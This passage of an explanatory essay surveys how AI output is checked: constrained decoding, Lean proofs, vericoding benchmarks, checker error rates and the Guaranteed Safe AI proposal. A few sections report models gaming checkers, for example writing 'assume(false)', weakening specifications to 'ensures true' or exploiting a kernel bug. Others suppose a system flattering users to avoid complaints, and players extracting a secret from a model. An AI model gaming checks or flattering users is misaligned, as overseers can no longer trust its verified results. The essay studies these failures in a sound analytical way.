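| The script uses a character who is not there | The script passes its instructions to the game, which runs them only if the character exists |
| The script reads beyond the end of a list | sLua has no lists, and game functions go through the items instead |
| A loop never ends | The game stops a `while` loop after 100 rounds |
| Functions call each other forever | A function can call only functions defined before it |
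| Effects trigger each other forever | The game triggers no further effects once three are in progress |

They proved that, under these restrictions, every script the decoder finishes will run to its end without an error. The proof assumes that the game's own functions never fail when a script calls them with arguments of the right types. It also sets no useful limit on running time, since three nested `while` loops could run for a million iterations.

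The test used eight themes, such as elemental magic, and each method wrote a set of four abilities for each theme ten times. The constrained model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from 2024. It finished more sets successfully than the same model without constraints, and more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model at the time. But when the models could retry after an error, Claude produced slightly more sets of the highest quality, 38 out of 80 against 33. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work.

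Constrained decoding ran at 7.6 tokens per second, compared with 18.9 without constraints. The decoder draws a token and then tests it, and most tokens pass immediately. Preparing a table of allowed tokens for every segment would have slowed decoding to about two tokens per second, because the rules change with each new variable.

The constrained model failed only when it did not finish within 1,500 tokens. In one case, it apparently tried to write a comment, which sLua does not allow. It wrote a slash, the first character of a comment in many languages, and the parser accepted this as a division sign. The model then tried to start comments with two hyphens, but the parser accepted only the first, as a minus sign, and the script became an endless calculation. In another case, the parser blocked the model's most probable continuation after `return`, so the model wrote `return true and` instead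 and kept repeating the pattern.

These scripts were valid at every step but unfinished, and the theorem covers only finished scripts. The game needs a fallback, such as a handmade ability, just as a generate-and-test program does when it runs out of time.

### What a valid form leaves open

The guarantee carries over from levels to text when a program can decide whether an unfinished text has a valid ending. This is possible for many data formats and, with enough restrictions, for the types and even the termination of small programs. In sLua, the guarantee depends as much on the restrictions as on the decoder. Game scripts can work without lists and unlimited loops, but most other software cannot.

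Constraining the form of a model's output does not guarantee that the output is true. If a field for the capital of Australia accepts any city, the decoder will allow Sydney as readily as Canberra. A developer could restrict the field to Canberra, but would then have no reason to ask the model. Constraints can use partial knowledge, such as the number of letters in the answer, but the model still chooses among the answers that remain.

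Each ability in *Dungeon Crawl Infinite* also includes a description for the player, which the model writes as part of the script. The parser ensures that the description is text, but not that it is accurate. A spell described as healing the player that does damage instead would still satisfy the theorem, and someone would have to run the finished script to notice the error.

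## Testing and selecting model output, 2021 to 2026

A developer who cannot rule out errors while a model is writing can still use generate-and-test, asking the model for many answers to the same question and keeping one that passes a checker. A program can also send the checker's error messages back to the model and ask for a revision, as ScriptDoctor does. As with random mazes, the amount of computation rises when few drafts pass.

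In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to score solutions to school mathematics problems and used the scores to select answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) splits success into two conditions, that at least one answer is right and that the checker picks it. More attempts help with the first condition, but less than the average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer to 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested. With far more attempts the figure reaches 98%, but choosing the most common answer to each problem still gets only about 43% right.

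### Six kinds of checker

| Checker | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A statement that does not say what its author meant |
| Type checker | No run of the program can have certain kinds of error | Wrong results of the right type |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on chosen inputs | Errors on all other inputs |
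| Simulation | The output worked in the simulated runs | Anything the simulation omits or gets wrong |
| Learned score | The output resembles examples marked as good | Wrong answers that look right |
| Another model's judgment | A model considers the output acceptable | Mistakes that also fool the judge |

The order is roughly from most to least trustworthy, but a trustworthy checker may cover very little. A type checker covers every possible input, yet it accepts an addition function that always returns 0, an error that a single unit test would probably catch. Simulations vary widely in reliability, and the simplified *Lode Runner* player shows how misleading one can be. Luo and colleagues cite research in which automated and human playtesters found different defects in the same games.

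Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish proof checkers from tests and model judges. A proof checker accepts no wrong proofs, so a program can keep sampling proofs until one passes. The checker may reject or time out on some correct proofs, but this only means more attempts.

### Mathematics that a computer checks

Lean, the proof assistant used to check Bhat and colleagues' proof about constrained decoding, is the most popular one among mathematicians. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into a proof assistant's language by hand. Translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

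In 2026 AI systems began to do this work largely on their own. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Anthropic's Claude models produced the 13-million-line proof in 11 days. According to a longer Anthropic report, people wrote no mathematics or Lean code except the one-line statement of the theorem. Days later, OpenAI announced a proof, with a version in Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

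The number of failed attempts does not affect the validity of a proof that passes. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean code in August, Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that the company had not said how many other problems its model had failed to solve. Readers would need that number to judge the model's ability or the cost per result, but not to know whether the ten theorems are true. The number of failed attempts matters more when people choose the answers. For some problems in the First Proof challenge, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment.

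### Does the theorem say what it should?

A proof assistant establishes only the formal statement, and Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, adds that the result depends on the axioms and assumptions used. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of an incorrect version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

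People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. For example, if the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true and Lean would accept a proof of it, but Fermat had already proved that case himself.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard could compare the theorem statement in the Anthropic proof with the one in Mathlib, the mathematical library that Lean's users share. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a program confirmed that the two matched. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard also asked an agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it found.

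Some statements are much harder to check. Xena discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

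On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, averaging about three hours of model work each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. But having Lean code does not mean that Lean has checked a paper's main result. Xena examines 290 theorems with code (somewhat fewer than 45% of the papers) and finds that for around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean theorem corresponds only to Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

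A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. A model that gets stuck translating an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The formal theorem is then proved, but the written argument may still be wrong.

Finally, Lean can contain errors. A small core program, the kernel, checks every finished proof, and other programs can check the same proof independently, as de Moura explains in *Lean* (2026). In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. De Moura, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says that the developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report of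 it. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a second checker does not always help. That checker did not have the same bug, but a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different one in the second checker. The Lean release of September 2026 fixed three more kernel bugs, all found by using AI to attack the system. Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but a model that searches for any way to pass might find one.

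### Programs that come with proofs

The same method works for software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines vericoding as a task in which a model receives a formal specification and writes a program along with a proof that the program meets it. One task is to add two binary numbers. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the two inputs, but it doesn't prescribe a method of addition.

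Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Dafny and Verus, which works with the programming language Rust, use an automatic solver for most of the logic, and the model adds hints where the solver gets stuck. In Lean, the model must write the proof itself. They tested nine models, usually giving them five attempts per task and returning the error messages after each failure.

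| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The last column gives the figures that Bursuc and colleagues report as success rates, but a developer with a single model should expect a rate closer to the one in the middle column.

These results are from 2025, and models have improved quickly since then. *VeriContest* (2026) introduced about a thousand programming-competition tasks in Rust, with separate scores for writing the specification, the code and the proof. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 92.18% of the tasks on the first attempt and an adequate specification for 48.31%. Given both the specification and the code, it proved that the code met the specification for only 13.95%.

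Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems derived from the benchmark's 1,007 problems. Half the proofs took less than 3.4 minutes, and the median cost was $1.20. The two results are not directly comparable. Serbanuta and colleagues used their company's own tool, replaced Verus with Lean and let the model submit each proof up to 40 times, although Lean accepted 71% of the proofs on the first submission. They also ran the benchmark's original Verus procedure on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and Opus 5.5 failed on only one. Improvements in the model itself therefore probably explain much of the gain.

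Larger tasks are still difficult. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write and verify 43 whole multi-module software projects, and the best agent fully solved 27. The agents tended to prove each requirement separately, but the harder projects needed a shared library of intermediate results. In *AutoSpec* (2026), Opus 5.5 succeeded on 73.0% of 159 proof tasks.

### Verified programs that do the wrong thing

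Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A good specification requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Without the first requirement, a program could return 100 for the list 5, 3, 7, and without the second it could return 3. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an even weaker specification, which requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets it, and Dafny will verify that program.

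The specification may also be missing. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier vericoding system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those did not state what the result should be, so Dafny checked little more than that they would finish without certain errors. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a requirement in a separate specification, though some of the other 98.1% stated a useful requirement directly in the program. The example in the system's prompt had no such requirement either, so the model may have copied its form.

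Their own system rejects any program without a link to the specification. Even so, 11.48% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.82% failed on another. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and errors in the tests. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that were badly translated from another language.

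A correct specification can also omit something the user needs. In *AxDafny* (2026), a system verified 52 of 100 programming-competition tasks of medium difficulty, but only 6 of the 52 programs passed the original tests. Another 44 were too slow and 2 ran out of memory. The proofs were valid but covered only the programs' results, not the competition's limits on time and memory.

Testing specifications with wrong answers can expose weak ones. *VeriContest* includes altered test cases that a correct specification must reject, and Serbanuta and colleagues used them to check 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications. An AI agent reviewed the rest, some only by sample. A specification can also be impossible to meet. For example, no program can return an element of every list, because some lists are empty. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is unsatisfiable or that the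 reference program is wrong, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

### What a flawed checker costs

Most questions have no formal specification, so the checker will sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose a share p of a model's answers is right, and the checker passes right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Then a share pt of all answers is right and passes, while a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. The share of accepted answers that are right is:

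```
pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)
```

This formula does not depend on the number of samples, so drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes but does not make a passing sample more likely to be correct.

Iyengar reports that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, a judge chosen at random from eight language models passed 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge passes about 186 right answers and 406 wrong ones, so only 31% of the accepted answers are right. With 10,000 answers and the same proportion right, both counts are ten times as large and the share is still 31%.

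The checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which here is 1.84. Since t cannot exceed 1, a checker that already passes most right answers can improve only by passing fewer wrong ones. The next table shows the share of accepted answers that are right for three values of f, with t fixed at 93.1%.

| Right before checking | f = 50.7% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 95% | 99% |
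| 20% | 31% | 82% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 16% | 48% |

If only 1% of a model's answers are right, then even with a checker that accepts every right answer and rejects 99% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Proof assistants suit hard problems well because they accept almost no wrong proofs, so a single success among thousands of failures is still reliable.

Asking more judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority verdict from nine calls instead of the verdict from one raised t from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it raised f from 50.7% to 53.4%, so t/f fell slightly. On a set of science questions, however, nine calls reduced f and raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

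### When more attempts do harm

The formula applies to one question or to a fixed mix of answers. When a program works through many questions, drawing answers to each until one passes, the mix changes because hard questions take the most draws. Their accepted answers are also the least reliable.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model's answers are right 50% of the time on easy questions and 1% of the time on hard ones. The checker passes 93.1% of right answers (t) and 5% of wrong ones (f). If the program draws one answer per question, it submits a right answer to 24% of the questions, a wrong answer to 4%, and no answer to the rest. If it keeps drawing until an answer passes, it submits a right answer to 55% and a wrong answer to 45%. A user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would prefer the single draw.

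Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. They used HumanEval's original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, however many attempts they were allowed.

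Stroebl and colleagues concluded that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar, using similar data, reports that the false-positive rate rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both are right, because they measure different things. Iyengar's figure is f, the share of wrong programs that pass. It is higher for strong models because their mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and all correct programs pass. With Iyengar's values of f, 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

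The models in both studies are now old. Still, the trend suggests that developers should remeasure the checker's error rates after switching to a better model, because a test suite that caught most of the old model's mistakes may miss many of the new model's.

### Searching for the checker's mistakes

A model that learns from a checker's verdicts, or receives its error messages, can find the checker's mistakes far more often than random sampling, which finds them only by chance. The *Lode Runner* generator learned to avoid digging because its checker did not account for it. Luo and colleagues mention a similar risk in learned simulators, where a game-playing program can exploit errors in the simulated world. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training a model on a flawed checker's verdicts may teach it to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

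Models can use such tricks on proof checkers too. In their experiments, Bursuc and colleagues found several ways models could pass without doing the task. A model could write `assume(false)`, which tells the checker to accept a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. It could also replace the requirement with `ensures true`, which every program meets. Their software now rejects `assume(false)` and stops models from editing the specification.

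Ye and colleagues go further. They take only the parts that the agent was allowed to write and copy them into a fresh version of the project. They also reject proofs that rely on new axioms, and use both fixed rules and a language model to look for subtler tricks, such as making the program that runs differ from the one in the proof. But the language model is a checker from the bottom row of the table, so it may miss some tricks.

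### Guarantees that hold on average

A developer who has only a learned score can still get a statistical guarantee. Conformal methods turn a score of unknown quality into a checker with a known average error rate.

Suppose the developer wants at most 5% of wrong answers to pass. They collect 99 answers that people have already marked as wrong, compute a score for each and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. A new wrong answer passes only if it scores above the threshold, which would put it among the top five of the 100. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so its chance of passing is 5%. (Ties can only lower this chance if the rule is that an answer must beat the threshold.)

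If the score is useless, the argument still holds, but the checker will also reject about 95% of the right answers. Another common version returns a set of possible answers for each question, using a threshold chosen so that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. A poor score leads to large sets, which meet this guarantee but give the user little information.

This 5% is an average over all wrong answers and over the possible choices of the 99 examples. The checker might pass 1% of wrong answers in arithmetic and 15% in geometry. The guarantee also limits only f, so if 1% of a model's answers are right, at most about 17% of the accepted answers will be right. It covers one new answer at a time. If a program draws 20 wrong answers to different questions, at least one will pass about 61% of the time.

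A threshold set on old cases is reliable only if new cases resemble them. Iyengar shows that a change of model can break this assumption. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 learned scores passed wrong answers from a larger model more often than those from a smaller one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each model. Training a model to raise its score would also break the assumption, because the model would learn to produce wrong answers of a kind that was rare among the old cases.

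Even when the assumption holds, a statistical guarantee may be too loose to use. Iyengar also built a program that decides how many answers to generate and how many judge calls to make, and proved a limit on how far its choice can fall short of the best one. With 70 example tasks and 70 new ones, the limit was about 60 percentage points, although the actual shortfall was about one point or less. More examples would tighten the limit, but people would have to mark them, and they would need some agreement about which answers are right.

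## Properties that resist specification, 2024 to 2026

People argue about whether an answer is honest, harmless or good advice, but not about whether a maze has a path. Much of the argument concerns things outside the text, such as who reads the answer and what they do afterwards.

A property can be hard to specify even when the developer writes the game's rules. In a detective game, for example, a language model might play six suspects and have to avoid giving away the murderer before the final scene. If the murderer is the gardener, a filter can block every sentence that contains the gardener's name, but the model can still identify the gardener with a description, a rhyme or a translation. If the player proposes that "rain" should mean "yes", a remark about the weather can answer any yes-or-no question. Solvers that generate levels search a fixed set of pieces and positions, but no fixed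 set contains every possible hint.

Suppose each of five answers clears a different suspect. None names the murderer, and any one is a fair clue, but a player who has heard all five knows who did it. A checker that tests one answer at a time passes them all. In the dungeon made of ten small mazes, a program could test each maze separately because no maze affected the others. Here the checker has to keep a record of what it has released and to whom, since two players can share the answers they receive.

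Some players will also try to get the secret out of the model. If an ordinary question reveals it one time in ten thousand and a cleverly worded one does so one time in a hundred, a designer who tests with ordinary questions measures only the lower rate. A player who makes 100 clever attempts has a 63% chance of success, even without learning from the failures, and can then tell other players which wording worked. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

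Outside a game, the same text can be right for one reader and wrong for another. "Take the dose printed on the packet" is good advice for most adults but dangerous for someone whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. A checker whose only input is the text must return the same result for both readers, so it can't be both sound and complete. It either approves advice that harms one reader or rejects advice that would help the other. A developer could add the reader's kidney function to the input, but other medicines, allergies and pregnancy matter too, and the list has no obvious end.

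Generate-and-test runs into a different problem when the output is an action, because a payment that has already gone out can't be thrown away like a bad maze. To test a command before running it, the program has to predict what the command will do, which again takes a model of the world.

A single failure may also do far more harm than a broken level. Suppose an agent saves its owner £1 on each task but causes a loss of £50,000 once in 10,000 tasks. On average it loses £4 per task, although it succeeds 99.99% of the time. It saves money overall only if such losses occur less than once in 50,000 tasks, and showing that by testing would take about 150,000 tasks in a row without one. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is weak, because a car that averages one failure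 per million miles has a 37% chance of such a record. They add that the record would be a poor guide if other drivers later became more aggressive around these cars.

### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want developers of potentially dangerous systems to provide more than test results. They call their proposal Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts, all of which the maze already has in miniature:

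| Part | In the maze | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| World model: what may follow from an output | The player can step up, down, left or right into an open cell | Roads, weather, other vehicles and pedestrians, and how each may behave |
| Safety specification: which outcomes are acceptable | Some sequence of moves reaches the exit | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller core for unfamiliar conditions |
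| Verifier: evidence that the output meets the specification in the model | Marking cells outward from the start | A proof, or a proven upper limit on the chance of a violation |

In the simplest arrangement, the verifier must approve every output before it reaches the world. This is generate-and-test with a sound verifier, so it doesn't matter how the AI produced the output or whether anybody understands the AI. The world model is new, and it lets the verifier check outcomes as well as text.

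Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Ordinary tests and automated attacks are in the lower half, a proven limit on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read is at level 10. Their highest level for world models needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. A program that sorts a list could have such a guarantee, since nothing outside the computer affects what counts as sorted.

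They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it can stop once it has met the hard constraint. A powerful system given a score that can always rise has a reason to keep raising it.

### How exact must the model be?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of certain internal bugs, but this proved nothing about the descent, the hardware or the landing site. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so removing every software failure would lower the failure rate to roughly 40%.

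*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's supporters, accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but adds that the model need not be exact, provided it includes everything that could really happen. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough for the proof.

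In the maze example, suppose the designer wants every route to pass through the centre but does not know whether the finished game will allow diagonal steps. To be safe, the designer can require that the player can finish without diagonal steps and cannot avoid the centre even with them. Of the 21 mazes that are correct under the ordinary rules, 8 meet this stricter requirement and are correct whether or not the game allows diagonal steps. The designer gives up the other 13, which may have been fine.

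Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way. The model lists a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier has to approve the output for every one of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology. It would be sound to assume that anybody might react to any text in any way, but the verifier would then reject everything, even "good morning", because somebody might respond to it by doing something terrible. The hard part is to find a set of reactions that includes those of every real reader but is small enough to let useful answers through.

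Dickson is most persuasive on biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and calls the task "wildly past the state of the art". A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the proposal was for something much narrower, machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

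Dalrymple and colleagues' paper contains both versions. It is realistic to prove that a machine refuses everything on a fixed list, though the proof does not cover dangers missing from the list. In another of their examples, the verifier must reject any sequence that someone could use to make harmful substances, and Dickson's objection applies fully to this example.

Dickson also says that supporters expect a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, now the science and technology lead of a British programme that grew out of these ideas, replies that the specification can contain probabilities and that the aim is a known level of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% for ten steps and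 37% for a thousand.

The formula is the reason they suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. It also supports part of Dickson's case. Somebody has to estimate ε by comparing the model with the world, so a guarantee about real outcomes is only as reliable as that estimate. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot whose simulator represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but its simulator has no proven limit on its errors. The example therefore shows that a rough model can be useful, but not whether one can be proved sound.

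### A British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on the proposal. According to the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan in early 2024 was to show AI doing economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in areas where mistakes are dangerous. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check its outputs first.

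Most of that plan has changed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without its help. It moved the £18 million set aside for this to software tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned funding call for applications in the physical world, but let the existing first-phase projects finish. The team on one of these projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

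The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will use AI to help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a much safer channel than an open chat window, but it has concluded that this came too late because high-risk AI is already openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

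ARIA cancelled the call that would have tested more world models of physical systems, so none of this shows that such models fail. Dickson had asked for one proof about a physically deployed system, and the cancellation leaves that request without the answer ARIA had planned to give. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted proofs about what an AI does, but most of the new work uses AI to produce proofs about ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds supports this work but denies that it can replace research on the safety of AI itself. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though the programme ends in late 2027.

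### Proofs about every input

A verifier that approves outputs one at a time doesn't need to prove anything about the network that produced them. A claim about every input does require such a proof. For a small network this can be straightforward. Many networks use units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Suppose a controller compares two sensor readings, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

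```
h1 = max(0, x − y)
h2 = max(0, y − x)
output = h1 + h2
```

We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Testing can't settle this, because there are infinitely many readings. A fast method is to calculate the range of each unit separately and then add the ranges. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because calculating the ranges separately leaves out the fact that the two units are never positive together.

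The verifier can recover that fact by splitting the problem into two cases that cover every possible input. If x is at least y, then h2 is 0, and if x is less than y, then h1 is 0. In both cases the output is at most 1.

Each unit of this kind is either positive or zero, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A good verifier rules out large groups of cases at once, as an ASP solver does with unfinished mazes. But language models in public use have billions of weights and combine values in more complicated ways than these networks do.

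Besides size, a second difficulty is that some properties are hard to specify. "The output never exceeds 1" is easy to write down, but nobody has a formula for "every photograph of a stop sign". Researchers who verify image classifiers often prove instead that no slight change to one particular photograph alters the label. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but all of them are close to that photograph. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system when a component's correct behavior cannot be defined. For example, an engineer who cannot define correct object detection may still be able to state that the car must not hit anything.

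One way around the size of a network is to replace it with a short program that can be verified. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers from examples. An automated method turned what it had learned into a Python program, and the team then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training examples. The speaker calls this a toy example. It works because a short program for addition exists, and there may be no short program for a task like giving advice.

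Ammann hopes AI can search for certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that prove a property and are much easier to check than to find. For a control system, a certificate may be a function that assigns each state a number that keeps falling until the system settles, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. But Ammann wrote in May 2026 that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, even though a grid has voltages and frequencies to keep within limits. Honesty lacks such obvious measures, and it is hard to think of a number that should fall as a conversation becomes more honest.

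### From a wish to a specification

When programs find and check the proofs, people still have to decide what to prove. Ammann expects that people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people write and audit them. Models have been worse at writing specifications than at programming. In the VeriContest results of May 2026, the best model wrote correct code nearly twice as often as it wrote an adequate specification, even though competition problems are far more precise than most requests.

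Dalrymple and colleagues outline a way to train a model for this kind of translation. The model turns informal mathematics into formal statements, and a prover tries to prove them. A proved statement becomes training data if it also helps to prove other results, as its informal counterpart does. The prover will reject most false translations but not those that are merely too weak, so the method depends on how well the usefulness test catches them.

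They also propose using AI to find examples on which two candidate specifications disagree. Suppose one programmer writes a path checker that allows diagonal steps and another writes one that doesn't. The checkers would disagree, for example, on a small maze in which the centre is open and the other six cells are walls, because the player can leave the start only diagonally. A designer who had never thought about diagonal steps could see at once whether this maze is acceptable, as the *Refraction* team could with the pieces packed into a corner. But the comparison would have revealed nothing if both programmers had allowed diagonal steps.

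Examples help less when people disagree about them. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, and point out that in borderline cases people dispute whether anyone came to harm. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid having to predict outcomes, but someone would then have to read its beliefs reliably.

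A developer can instead measure something that usually accompanies harm, such as complaints. This may work until a system learns to reduce complaints, which it could do by giving better advice or by flattering users so that they don't complain, much as the *Lode Runner* generator satisfied its checker by avoiding digging.

### Rules in prose

The companies that run large language models mostly use prose to specify how their models should behave. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue their own idea of what benefits humanity.

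OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that more capable models take actions with larger consequences and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules and that users and developers can change most of those that remain.

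The revised text describes a dilemma familiar to people who write specifications. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases their author didn't foresee, but a model that decides for itself what the author really wants replaces the author's judgment with its own. OpenAI says the model should point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. For example, it can suggest that the user may regret an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

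A specification in prose can guide a reader in cases that nobody listed, while a logic program allows any output its author forgot to rule out. But prose has no built-in checker, so a person or a model has to interpret an instruction such as "act with care", and two readers may judge the same answer differently. On a scale from 0 to 7, Dalrymple and colleagues place a natural-language specification interpreted by an opaque AI at level 2.

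Well-chosen examples could narrow the disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in hard cases. Similarly, if the only example mazes are a fully open grid and a fully walled one, they illustrate "solvable" correctly but do not show whether diagonal steps are allowed.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic presents its document as a guarantee. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that its models' behaviour might not always match the document, even though it plays a central part in their training.

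### Changing the problem until it has an answer

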